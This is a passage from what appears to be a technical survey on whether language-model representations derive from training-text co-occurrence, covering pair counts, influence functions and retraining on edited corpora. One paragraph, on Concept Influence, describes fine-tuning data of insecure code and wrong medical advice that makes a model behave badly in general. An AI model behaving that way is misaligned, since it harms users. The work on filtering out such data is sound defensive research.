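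They inserted the words in several ways, such as three tokens at the start or one three-token phrase at a random position, and kept the largest effect. They counted a feature as weakly driven by words if d was at least 0.2, partially driven if it was at least 0.5, and driven if it was at least 0.8. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, between 45 and 90 percent of the features were at least weakly driven. In the 14 combinations that used the main models, 23 to 66 percent of the features showed a large effect.

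Some of the evidence behind the larger range is weak. Keeping the best of several insertion methods makes a feature more likely to reach an effect of 0.2 by chance. The effect is also measured against the feature's usual variation in ordinary text, not against its strength during reasoning, so a feature could rise slightly at an inserted *wait* and much more when a model reconsiders a step. Features with large effects are more convincing cases of word detection.

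Ma and colleagues ran a second test on 248 features that had passed the first, with at most 20 from each combination. Gemini 3 Pro read passages that activated a feature and guessed what the feature detects. It then tried to write text without reasoning that raised the feature above half its maximum activation, and to paraphrase reasoning passages so that the activation fell below 5 percent of the maximum but the meaning stayed the same. It had up to ten rounds. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 with high confidence. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

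The sparsity penalty may itself favour such cues. If the SAE's directions are perpendicular to each other, the penalty shrinks every strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Suppose a cue like *wait* contributes 1 along a single direction, and everything else about the reasoning also has a total size of 1 but is spread randomly over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while the rest loses about 99 percent of its squared size. Ma and colleagues prove this more generally. Their proof assumes that reasoning is spread thinly over many directions, which is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it.

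The result of 0 out of 248 may also mean that no feature could pass. A language model with access to the activations and enough attempts might find exceptions to almost any label, including a correct one. Running the same procedure on features with an undisputed meaning, such as one that fires on French text, would show how often it rejects a correct label. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison, and accept that a model may represent reasoning across many features.

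## Tracing a representation to the training text behind it

When a model's training text is public, researchers can search it for the source of a representation. They can count how often the relevant words occur, alone or together, and check whether the counts predict the representation. They can also estimate how the representation would change if particular documents had more or less weight in training. Word-vector baselines also rely on the statistics of a large body of text, but usually not the text the model was trained on.

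### Counting the pairs behind linear facts

Hernandez and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model's computation from the subject of a fact to its object is sometimes close to linear. A linear map worked for over 80 percent of countries and their largest cities, but for less than 30 percent of stars and their constellations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues investigated what explains such differences by counting word pairs for 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital.

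Suppose the prompt is "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation for *Miles Davis* in a middle layer, and let o be the final activation, from which the model predicts *trumpet*. The network computes o from s in a complicated way, but near any one subject sᵢ a linear formula approximates it:

F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + J(s − sᵢ)

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in o changes when a number in s changes slightly. To get one map for a whole relation, the researchers

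1. took eight facts of the same kind, each in a prompt with a few other examples,
2. averaged the eight Jacobians to get a matrix W, and averaged F(sᵢ) − Jsᵢ to get a constant b,
3. multiplied W by a number chosen for each relation, because the average underestimates the slope, and
4. used the result to predict o for other subjects.

A probe learns its weights from labels, whereas W and b come from the network's own computation, so the map has much less opportunity to learn the task by itself.

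One score, faithfulness, is how often the map gives the same next word as the model. The other, causality, is how often using the map to edit a subject's activation makes the model give a different, chosen answer, such as that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Merullo and colleagues preferred causality because models early in training often give the same word for every subject, and such a model can score well on faithfulness.

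For the counts, they used OLMo, a family of models whose training text the Allen Institute for AI has published. They searched about two trillion tokens for 10,488 subjects and objects, and counted a co-occurrence whenever both members of a pair appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, an older open model, they used counts per document from its own training text. Across relations, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the average count. Above a certain count, average causality exceeded 0.9:

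| Model | Weights | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

The paper's abstract gives the first two figures in the opposite order. For OLMo-7B, the threshold is about one co-occurrence per billion tokens. The timing of the co-occurrences also seems to matter little. After only 41 billion tokens of training, relations whose pairs had already co-occurred often enough were very likely to have good maps.

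Merullo and colleagues used the relationship in reverse, fitting a regression that estimates how often a term like *The Beatles* occurred in the training text from how well the linear maps involving it work. It was much more accurate than a regression on the model's probabilities and accuracy alone, and its error stayed low on a second model with different training text. The estimates are approximate, but they could provide some information about the training text of models whose weights are public but whose training text is not.

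Causality measures whether the model uses a representation, so a high score is not evidence against the co-occurrence null. The counts don't prove the null either, because the thresholds are averages over all the pairs in a relation, and some relations below them also had good maps. The model also recalls pairs that co-occur often more accurately. Frequent mention might therefore produce reliable knowledge of a fact in some other way, and the linear map might follow from that knowledge.

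### How much of a model's predictions counts explain

Counts can also predict a model's output. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, took words in sentences that appear in none of the models' training text and tried to predict the logarithm of the probability that a model gives each word. They used a linear regression on

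- the word's frequency,
- its 5-gram probability, which is how often it follows the four words before it (or fewer, if those four never occur together), and
- its similarity to the context, measured as the cosine between its static vector and the average vector of the words before it.

These explained 86 to 98 percent of the variance at their peak, depending on the model. The peak came early in training, when a model's predictions follow word frequency most closely. The fit then fell sharply before levelling off. It fell furthest in the largest models, which had 12 billion weights, but stayed above 50 percent even there. By then the largest models were also doing better than smaller ones on standard benchmarks, and Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the largest models' predictions reflect more complex cues at that stage.

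A regression can explain a high share of the variance in these probabilities and still miss much of what a model has learned. Much of the variation is between common and rare words, just as most of the variation in latitude is between countries. A model could have learned a great deal that matters for only a few words in each passage, and this would hardly affect the share of variance explained.

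If a partly trained checkpoint is used as the null network for word frequency, the early peak suggests choosing the one whose predictions the regression fits best.

### Number frequency and the number line

Small numbers appear in text far more often than large ones, and language models tend to place numbers on a compressed line, with 10 and 20 further apart than 1,010 and 1,020. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) derives a link between these facts. Suppose a model places each number n at a point φ(n) on a line of fixed length and reads positions with a fixed amount of noise. The steeper φ is near n, the easier it is to tell n from its neighbours. If the benefit of telling numbers apart is proportional to their frequency p(n), the best code maximises the sum of p(n) log φ′(n), and the solution is

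φ′(n) ∝ p(n)

Each number gets a share of the line equal to its share of all mentions. If frequency falls as 1/n, the line is logarithmic. If it falls more slowly, the line is less compressed. For numbers from 1 to 1,000, the shares are:

| How numbers are placed | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency falls as 1/n | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Frequency falls as 1/n^0.75 | 17% | 30% | 53% |
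| Evenly spaced | 1% | 9% | 90% |

Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, found the predicted relationship in real models. They counted how often each whole number up to 10,000 appeared in four training corpora and measured how compressed the number line was in nine models trained on them. Models trained on corpora where frequency fell more slowly as numbers got larger had less compressed lines, and models with less compressed lines were better at comparing numbers. They describe the evidence as correlational. It is also limited, because four corpora give only four frequency curves, and models trained on different corpora usually differ in other ways too.

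The compression doesn't seem to come mainly from how numbers are written. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the logarithm of a number's size explained 55 to 63 percent of the variance in the distances between number representations, while its digit count explained 8 to 15 percent.

Frequency also predicts how much a number's representation varies across contexts. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 between frequency and this variation for 26 numbers. The representations of common numbers may vary more because those numbers appear in more varied contexts. But the common numbers are mostly small, so size could explain the correlation equally well. Round numbers such as 1,000, which are common for their size, would help separate the effects of frequency and size.

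### Where pair counts stop predicting

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that pair counts predicted less as training went on. Symbol grounding is the connection between words and the things they refer to. The main experiment used transcripts of conversations with children, which include written notes about what is happening. The researchers gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model had to learn that *book* in a note goes with *book* in speech.

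In the test, a note says that a child asked for a new book, and the speech begins "I love this". The measure is based on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the spoken word:

gain = surprisal after a note about something else − surprisal after a note about a book

Wu and colleagues measured this for 100 nouns at many points in training. At each point they also tested how well the number of 512-token chunks of training text containing both of a noun's tokens predicted its gain. In transformers, R² rose sharply at first and then fell, while the average gain kept growing. The pattern was similar, though slightly weaker, when images replaced the notes. They conclude that co-occurrence can't fully account for the gain.

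The fall in R² is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because R² measures how well the counts explain differences between nouns, not what caused the gain. Suppose a model needs about 50 joint occurrences to learn a pair. Early in training, only the common nouns have reached 50, so the counts predict which nouns show a gain. Once all the nouns have reached 50, the counts no longer predict this, even though the model learned every pair from co-occurrence. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds suggest that this kind of levelling off does happen.

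The comparison with LSTMs is more persuasive. Wu and colleagues trained them on the same transcripts, and R² kept rising, but the gain barely grew. Both kinds of network were trained on the same co-occurrences, but only the transformers learned to use them well. The researchers traced the difference to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a 12-layer transformer, some heads carried information from the noun in the note to the place where the model predicts the spoken word. Switching off these heads, about seven on average, raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, whereas switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads gave 4.76.

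The model may well have learned from co-occurrence that the two tokens for *book* belong together. But finding the relevant noun in a new note is a further step that a table of pair counts cannot perform.

### Influence functions

An influence function scores every training example by how much the trained model would change if that example had slightly more weight. Researchers using one don't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do when counting. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the method, which comes from statistics.

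Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. At the minimum, the examples' gradients cancel out. (The gradient of an example's loss, ∇L(z), is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest.) Giving example z a little extra weight ε upsets the balance by ε∇L(z), and the weights shift by Δθ until it is restored:

H Δθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

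H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how quickly the average gradient changes as the weights move. Removing an example corresponds to ε = −1/n.

The simplest "model" is a single number θ fitted to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 4. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, and the second derivative is 1. The predicted effect of dropping it is

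Δθ = −(−1/5) × 1 × (−6) = −1.2

The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5. The estimate is too small because the formula still divides by five when only four examples remain. For a mean, the estimate is too small by the fraction of the data removed. The error is negligible for one document among millions, but it is 10 percent for a tenth of the data.

To get the effect on some quantity f that depends on the weights, we multiply by the gradient of f:

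influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Usually f is the model's loss on a test text, so the score shows which training examples help or harm that prediction. But f can be anything that changes smoothly with the weights, including the behaviour of one attention head or the output of a probe. If f were a longitude probe's output for Lyon, the scores would show which documents moved the probe's estimate east or west. We could then check whether those documents describe where Lyon is or merely share vocabulary with texts about nearby places.

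The Hessian is far too large to compute directly. A single layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 350 billion entries. The usual approximation, EK-FAC, builds that part from two 768-by-768 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the result.

### The text behind attention heads

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied this to two kinds of attention head in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B.

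For the induction head, f measured how much the head's output favours the correct continuation in repeated sequences of random tokens. The calculation covered only the head's own weights. The researchers scored roughly a million training samples from the period when each head forms. The most influential tenth of the samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. The top samples were highly repetitive and included XML files, LaTeX, database entries and strings of apparent garbage.

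They then trained the models again with changes to the data:

| Change during training | Effect on the head |
|---|---|
| Ignore the most influential samples (at most about 10 percent) | Forms later or more weakly |
| Ignore as many random samples | Almost none |
| Repeat the most influential samples | Forms sooner |
| Repeat as many random samples | Almost none |

This control shows that the scores find relevant text better than chance. A simple search for repetitive text might have done as well, so Chen and colleagues also tried samples that matched the influential ones in repeated two- and three-word sequences, source type, and entropy. The samples with the highest influence scores still had the strongest effect.

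Structure seems to matter more than content. A language model extracted patterns from the influential samples and wrote programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction scores by about 10 to 16 percent. Patterns found with the smallest model raised the largest model's score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns found with the largest model itself raised it only to 0.521.

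Induction heads also show that a mechanism can come from the statistics of the training text without being a word association. Repetition in the text causes them to form, but they also work on random sequences whose tokens may never have appeared together in training, so a co-occurrence null limited to particular word pairs can't explain them. Finding the data behind a representation doesn't by itself show whether it is an association or something more general. For induction heads, the test on random tokens shows that the mechanism is more general.

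### Directions and surface matches

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used a direction v in the activations as the target, so that f is v · h for some test text. The direction can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. They fine-tuned models on data that was half harmless and half bad. The bad half, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code, can make a model behave badly in general. They ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for evil, removed the highest-ranked ones, and retrained. This reduced the unwanted behaviour and worked better than ordinary influence functions across the datasets.

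Kowal and colleagues started from a direction partly because ordinary influence scores, which start from one test text, tend to favour training examples that share its words. They cite a 2022 study by Akyürek and colleagues in which keyword search matched or beat influence-based methods at finding the training text behind a fact. This bias matters for testing the co-occurrence null, because if the top documents for a sentence about Lyon share many of its words, the overlap may come from the method rather than the model.

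The fastest variant leaves out the Hessian and the gradients and takes the dot product of v with each training example's activation. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds instead of 1,170 seconds and often filtered the data about as well as influence functions did. But it finds text that activates the direction, which may not be the text that created it. For example, a probe for French places would respond to a page about Lyon even if the model had never trained on that page.

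*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) estimates how each fine-tuning example would shift the weights of a regression that predicts from 75 sparse autoencoder features whether a model will refuse a request. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, the regression is 69.6 percent accurate, only slightly better than the 68.0 percent from always giving the more common answer. An example's influence on the regression may therefore differ from its influence on the model's actual refusals.

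### Closed corpora and effects spread over many documents

Meta has not released Llama-2's training text, so nobody can count the pairs behind its map or trace the map to documents. Pythia's training text is public, so it suits this work better, although its map is less accurate. For common words, counts from another corpus may be good enough. When Michaelov and colleagues swapped the counts from two corpora, their results hardly changed. Counts for rare pairs, such as a small town and its district, may differ much more between corpora.

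The influence formula assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, but neural network training generally stops before reaching any minimum. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, so researchers replace it with an approximation and add a constant to its diagonal. Zhu and Cangelosi cite two studies in which the estimates disagreed with the results of removing an example and retraining. The experiments on attention heads show that the rankings can still be useful, but without retraining, a score is only a prediction of the effect of removing an example.

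Redundancy is a harder problem. If 10,000 documents each contain enough information to place Lyon in France, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence close to zero even though the model could not place Lyon without them. Chen and colleagues found something similar with induction heads. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the most influential samples, and they continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95 percent of the samples during part of training. The influential samples determined how soon the heads formed, but the tendency to form them came from the text as a whole. To find out whether a representation depends on such a widespread pattern, researchers have to remove the pattern from every document and retrain the model.

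## Retraining on edited text

Pair counts and influence scores suggest which text a representation came from, and a data edit can test the suggestion. Researchers change one statistic of the training text, leave the rest as it was, train a new model on the result and check whether the representation still forms. A complete experiment needs three models:

1. one trained on the original text,
2. one trained on text with the target edit, which removes the statistic in question, and
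3. one trained on text with a control edit, which changes just as much text but leaves that statistic alone.

All three should start from the same random weights and receive the text in the same order. The measure is then

effect = score after the control edit − score after the target edit

Without the control, a representation might fail to form simply because the model had less text or noisier text.

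A representation needs a statistic if it doesn't form once researchers remove that statistic from the training text, and the statistic is enough for it to form if it still does so after they remove nearly everything else. The co-occurrence null holds that co-occurrence is enough, so edits that leave little else test it most directly.

| Edit | Removes | Leaves | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
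| Delete sentences that contain a word pair or construction | Direct examples | Indirect evidence in other sentences | Less text, and the loss of everything else in those sentences |
| Swap the chosen words between documents | Their link to the surrounding text | Their frequencies and their order among themselves | False statements |
| Resample the chosen words at random | All their co-occurrences | Their frequencies | False statements |
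| Shorten the context | Links between distant words | Links between close words | A worse language model in general |
| Reorder the words | Word order | Which words share a sentence | Traces of the old order may remain |

### Ten versions of the same text

In language models, the vectors for numbers have periodic patterns. Part of the vector repeats every 10 numbers, and other parts every 2 or 5. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated which properties of the training text produce these patterns. They trained transformers with about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. Each whole number n from 0 to 999 was a single token, so it had one vector e(n) in the embedding table.

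They measured the patterns in two ways. The first looks for waves. For a period T, it multiplies each number's vector by a wave that repeats every T numbers and adds up the results:

power(T) = (1/N) ‖Σₙ e(n) e^(−2πin/T)‖²

Here N is 1,000. A spike at T means that the power there is well above the power at neighbouring periods. The second measure is a linear probe that predicts the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 10 the remainder is the last digit, and for T = 2 it shows whether the number is odd or even. The score on held-out numbers is Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect probe gets 100 percent:

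κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Two of the four kinds of edit left the text unchanged and restricted only how much of it the model could use at once. One of these divided the text into segments with at most 1, 2 or 8 numbers, which limited how many numbers the model could attend to together. The other cut the text into windows of 2 to 64 tokens. The remaining two kinds changed the numbers. One kept every word in place but replaced the numbers in each document with a run of numbers from other documents, in their original order. The other replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs overall.

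| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| 64-token windows | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| 8-token windows | 51.7 |
| 4-token windows | 47.4 |
| 1 number per segment | 45.0 |
| 2-token windows | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled at random | About 0 |

The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained after every edit, including random resampling, which preserves only each number's frequency. A list of how often each number occurs in the text has the same spikes, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 47 or 203. A spike is therefore not evidence that a model has learned co-occurrence, let alone arithmetic.

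Resampling reduced the probe's κ for the last digit to chance, so the model must learn last digits from context. This doesn't confirm the co-occurrence null, because resampling also destroys true statements about numbers, such as "a dozen is 12" and worked sums. If the model had learned last digits from those statements, κ would also have fallen to chance.

The short windows are more informative. In a window of two tokens, a model can learn only which token follows which, yet κ still reached 40.6, almost half the full score. On the same text, word2vec reached 29.3 and vectors computed from PMI reached 27.1. A language model can therefore beat static word vectors without learning anything beyond co-occurrence, so such a gap is weaker evidence that a model has learned something more, including in the case of places and dates. Context doesn't explain the difference either, because the probe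 uses the transformer's embedding table, which also has one fixed vector per number.

Two of the other edits test the surrounding text and the nearby numbers separately. κ is 45.0 with one number per segment, which leaves the model only the surrounding text, and 28.8 with swapped numbers, which leaves it only the sequence of numbers. Fu and colleagues conclude that the two signals complement each other, which seems right. However, both scores may understate what the model could learn from each signal alone, because the edits have side effects. Segments end halfway between numbers, so passages with many numbers also have very short contexts, and swapping teaches the model false associations as well as removing true ones.

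Low probe scores also need careful interpretation. For the unedited text, κ is only 63.5 for the remainder after division by 5, even though the last digit determines that remainder. A linear probe has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7, for example, in the same class, and it may be unable to do so if they form separate clusters.

### Why a spike does not separate the digits

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is not enough for a probe to succeed. Grouping the numbers by last digit and averaging the vectors in each group gives ten averages. The total power at period 10 and its overtones is N times the average squared distance of these ten averages from the overall average, so it measures how far apart the groups' centres are.

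If all ten centres coincide, the power is zero, and a logistic regression, the kind of probe they used, learns nothing. They claim this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. For example, suppose three even numbers lie at 1, 1 and −2 on a line and three odd numbers at −1, −1 and 2. Both averages are 0, but a cut at 0 still classifies four of the six correctly.

The other half of the theorem is the important one: the centres can be far apart while the groups overlap almost completely. Here is a simple case of their construction, which places each number on a line at

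position = last digit + b × number of tens

so that 47 has 4 tens and 110 has 11:

| b | Position of 38 | Position of 47 | Position of 110 | Best possible accuracy for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.003 | 7.004 | 0.011 | 100% |
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10.9% |

The centres of neighbouring groups are exactly 1 apart in both rows, so the power at period 10 is the same. Even with b = 1, that power is about 100 times the power at neighbouring periods, a clear spike. But the 1,000 numbers then share only 109 positions, and a probe has to give the same answer for every number at a position, so it can be right for at most one number per position, or 109 in total.

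The same thing happened in a trained network. An LSTM trained on the unedited text had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its vectors varied so much within each group that the probe stayed at chance:

| Network | κ, odd or even | κ, last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent network) | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
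| LSTM | Chance | Chance |

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are standard in transformers, and adding them to the LSTM removed much of the problem. Changing the training algorithm from Muon to the more common AdamW also lowered the transformer's κ for the last digit from 85.4 to 72.1. The statistics of the text don't determine a representation by themselves, so a precise co-occurrence null has to specify what kind of network learns from them.

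Other training data can produce the same separation of digits. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition problems. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into chunks of three, and κ was nearly perfect for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. To get each chunk of the answer, the model has to drop any multiple of 1,000 from a sum, so it has to work with remainders. When every number and sum was below 1,000, there was nothing to drop, and κ stayed near chance. In base 15, the models separated remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead. The separation of digits in an ordinary language model could therefore come from word associations, from sums in its training text or from both, and we can't tell which from the geometry alone.

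### Months without pairs of months

Deleting the most obvious source of a representation may not remove the representation. Karkada and colleagues, whose theory derives the circle of months from co-occurrence, took a table of normalised co-occurrence counts for 25,000 Wikipedia words and set the 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, the value for independent words. In 1,000-dimensional vectors computed from the edited table, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of the month vectors were close to the entries' original values.

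The months keep their order because their co-occurrences with seasonal words such as *ski* and *beach* are still in the table. A small example shows how these restore what the edit deleted. Take the four seasons and one helper word for each: *ski*, *blossom*, *beach* and *harvest*. Suppose the table has 1 for two words of the same season, −1 for opposite seasons and 0 for neighbouring ones. Deleting the seasons' entries with each other changes the row for winter like this:

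| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Ski | Blossom | Beach | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| After | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Vectors of two numbers can hold only the two strongest patterns in the table. *Ski* and *beach* have to point in opposite directions, with *winter* pointing the same way as *ski* and *summer* the same way as *beach*. The best fit gives *winter* and *summer* a dot product of −0.45, although the edited table has 0 for that pair. With ten helper words per season instead of one, the dot product is −0.85, close to the original −1.

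The general argument rests on Karkada and colleagues' model, in which the time of year affects how common many words are. The seasonal patterns in the table become stronger as the time of year affects more words, but deleting the pairs of months always changes the same 144 entries. In a large vocabulary, the deletion therefore hardly changes the strongest patterns.

Their experiments support this explanation. Ten seasonal words and the twelve months were enough to recover the calendar order, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen*, which have no season, were not. Adding helper words reduced the error, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones.

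Karkada and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of this kind, a 2020 study of analogies in which Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair such as *king* and *queen*. Word vectors trained on the remaining text could still complete the analogies. The likely reason is similar. Attributes such as gender and royalty also affect many other words.

If a language model retrained without any sentence that names two months still had the circle, that would refute only the narrow hypothesis that the circle depends on months occurring near each other. It would not show that the model learned the calendar from something other than co-occurrence, because the circle also survives this deletion in vectors built only from co-occurrence.

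A harsher edit could replace every month with a random one, but that would also destroy the facts about months, as the same edit did with numbers. A better test would use text in which the facts and the associations conflict. For example, researchers could add an invented calendar to the training text, state the order of its months, and describe neighbouring months with the vocabulary of opposite seasons. If the model arranged the months in the stated order, vocabulary couldn't explain that order.

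Karkada and colleagues edited a table of counts, not the text, and didn't retrain a language model. Deleting whole sentences from the text would also remove some of the pairs that link months to seasonal words. Their argument predicts that a language model's circle would survive that deletion too, but their experiment shows the circle surviving only in word vectors.

### Grammar without direct examples

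Linguists have used data edits to find out whether a model can learn a grammatical rule from indirect evidence. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, wrote 15 filters, each of which removes one kind of sentence from a Wikipedia corpus. One filter removes sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase. They then tested whether a model trained on the remaining text gives "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" a higher probability than the same sentence with *don't*. The model might succeed by combining what it learned from sentences with simpler subjects and from phrases like "a sketch of lights" in other positions.

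The experiment used 160 small models, half transformers and half LSTMs, with five random starts for each version of the text. Every version was cut to 2.4 million lines so that a difference in size couldn't explain the results. For most filters, accuracy on the matching test fell only slightly, though the filter for prepositional phrases was one of a few exceptions. Even where accuracy held up, the gap in probability between the right and the wrong sentence usually shrank, so counting only right answers hides part of an edit's effect.

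One filter, similar to the deletion of month pairs, removes sentences in which a demonstrative such as *these* directly precedes a test noun. The training text then never contains "these horses", but the model can still learn from "horses are" that *horses* is plural and from other nouns that *these* goes with plurals. Good performance shows that the model doesn't need the direct pair. Co-occurrence could still explain the result, because *horses* shares neighbouring words with other plurals that do follow *these*.

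In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) also looked for the indirect evidence. They studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which combine *a* with a plural noun. Such phrases appear in about 0.02 percent of the utterances in their 100-million-word training text. To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days".

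Models trained on the full text passed 70 percent of the items, and new models trained without any of the 2,448 detected examples still passed 47 percent. That is well above chance, which is 20 percent because a model passes an item when it scores the correct phrase highest among five versions. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 percent, which treats the four comparisons as independent even though they all involve the same correct phrase. Models that predict each word only from the previous one or three words passed no items.

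They also replaced the examples with versions in an ungrammatical order, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text passed 37 percent of the tests for the invented order but about 43 percent of those for the real one, which was absent from their training text. The rest of the English text evidently supports the real order but not the invented one.

To find out which parts of the text do so, they also removed related phrases. Models trained without phrases such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way" gave the construction a noticeably lower score, but removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars", which look most like the construction, had almost no effect. In the original text, adjectives follow *a* or *an* 14.6 times as often as numerals do, and removing enough sentences to make the two equally common also lowered the score. Part of what looks like an abstract rule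 may therefore be a preference about which kinds of words come next to each other.

Shuffling all the text is a more drastic edit. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on sentences with their words in random order. After further training on normal sentences, these models still did well on many standard language tasks. Sinha and colleagues concluded that word co-occurrence accounts for much of what such models gain from pretraining. Abdou and colleagues replied in 2022 that the models had retained information about word order. The original study had shuffled words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a longer word stayed together in the right order. They also found language tasks that require knowledge of word order, often a better grasp of it than the models could gain in the later training. An edit that seems to leave only co-occurrence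 may leave other information too, so researchers have to check what the edited text still contains.

### Missed examples and control edits

A deletion removes only the examples that the search finds. In a final check by hand, Misra and Mahowald's search found 17 of 18 examples of their construction. To test whether the missed examples could explain their results, they added 300 examples of an ungrammatical word order to the training data, far more than they thought they had missed. The models learned almost nothing from them. Exact filters are easier to make for a board game such as Othello, where researchers can withhold a whole class of games from training.

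Deletions also shrink the text, so Misra and Mahowald repeated other sentences to restore the original number of tokens. As a control, they removed as much text as in their largest deletion but kept the related phrases, and the score fell less than it did after the most damaging deletions. Equal numbers of lines don't always give equal numbers of tokens. The filter for prepositional phrases tends to remove long sentences, so the remaining text had about 4 percent fewer tokens than the full version.

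Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, matched their control more closely. Using the same corpus and grammar tests as Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, they excluded direct examples, then removed the 60,000 remaining sentences with the highest influence scores. For the control, they removed 60,000 other sentences with the same lengths and similar average word frequency. Each retrained model had the same initial weights and order of text as the model it was compared with. Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than the control did for all 15 grammatical phenomena and all five starting points. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of 12.

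Another control removed the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the tests. This did less damage than removing the influential sentences, so shared words alone don't explain which sentences mattered. The influential sentences contained part of the grammatical structure being tested more often than the random sentences did, typically at nearly five times the rate.

Some of the largest losses are harder to interpret because they occurred on phenomena the models had barely learned. The original models scored 55 percent on one of these and 31 percent on another, where guessing gives 50. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases, removing sentences may only shift a preference for particular words in the test sentences. Removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the indirect ones, but this doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more in general, because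 they chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence.

The experiments on numbers had no control that resampled as many other words, which would show how much damage comes from noisier text in general. Noise alone seems unlikely to explain performance falling to chance, since randomizing the numbers leaves all the other words intact, but it could explain some of the smaller differences between edits.

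### Cost and scale

Every extra condition multiplies the number of models to train. In an earlier study of how models learn to form questions, Warstadt (2023) trained 48 models to compare filtered with unfiltered text at four sizes and in two domains, with three runs of each. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models with groups of sentences removed, and the retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours. These models each had only 67 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the smallest Llama-2 model.

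Small models may also learn different structures from large ones. In Fu and colleagues' 300-million-weight models, κ for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance. But in Llama-3-8B, κ for division by 3 was 99.8, and in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, it was 84.4 for division by 7 and 92.0 for division by 9. These remainders don't follow from the last digit, so frequent round numbers can't explain the large models' results. Retraining the small models on edited text can't explain them either, because the small models had no such structure for an edit to remove. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khaddaj and colleagues, which found that changes in training data tend to affect small and large models similarly. This supports using small models to study the structures they do learn.

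In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) describe an experiment that needs much less compute and can be run on existing models. They train a model for a few steps on a single altered example and measure where else its predictions change. For instance, after training it to put *glam* in place of *duck* in "A duck quacks", they would check whether *glam* also becomes more likely in other sentences about the bird, and whether it does in sentences about duck as food.

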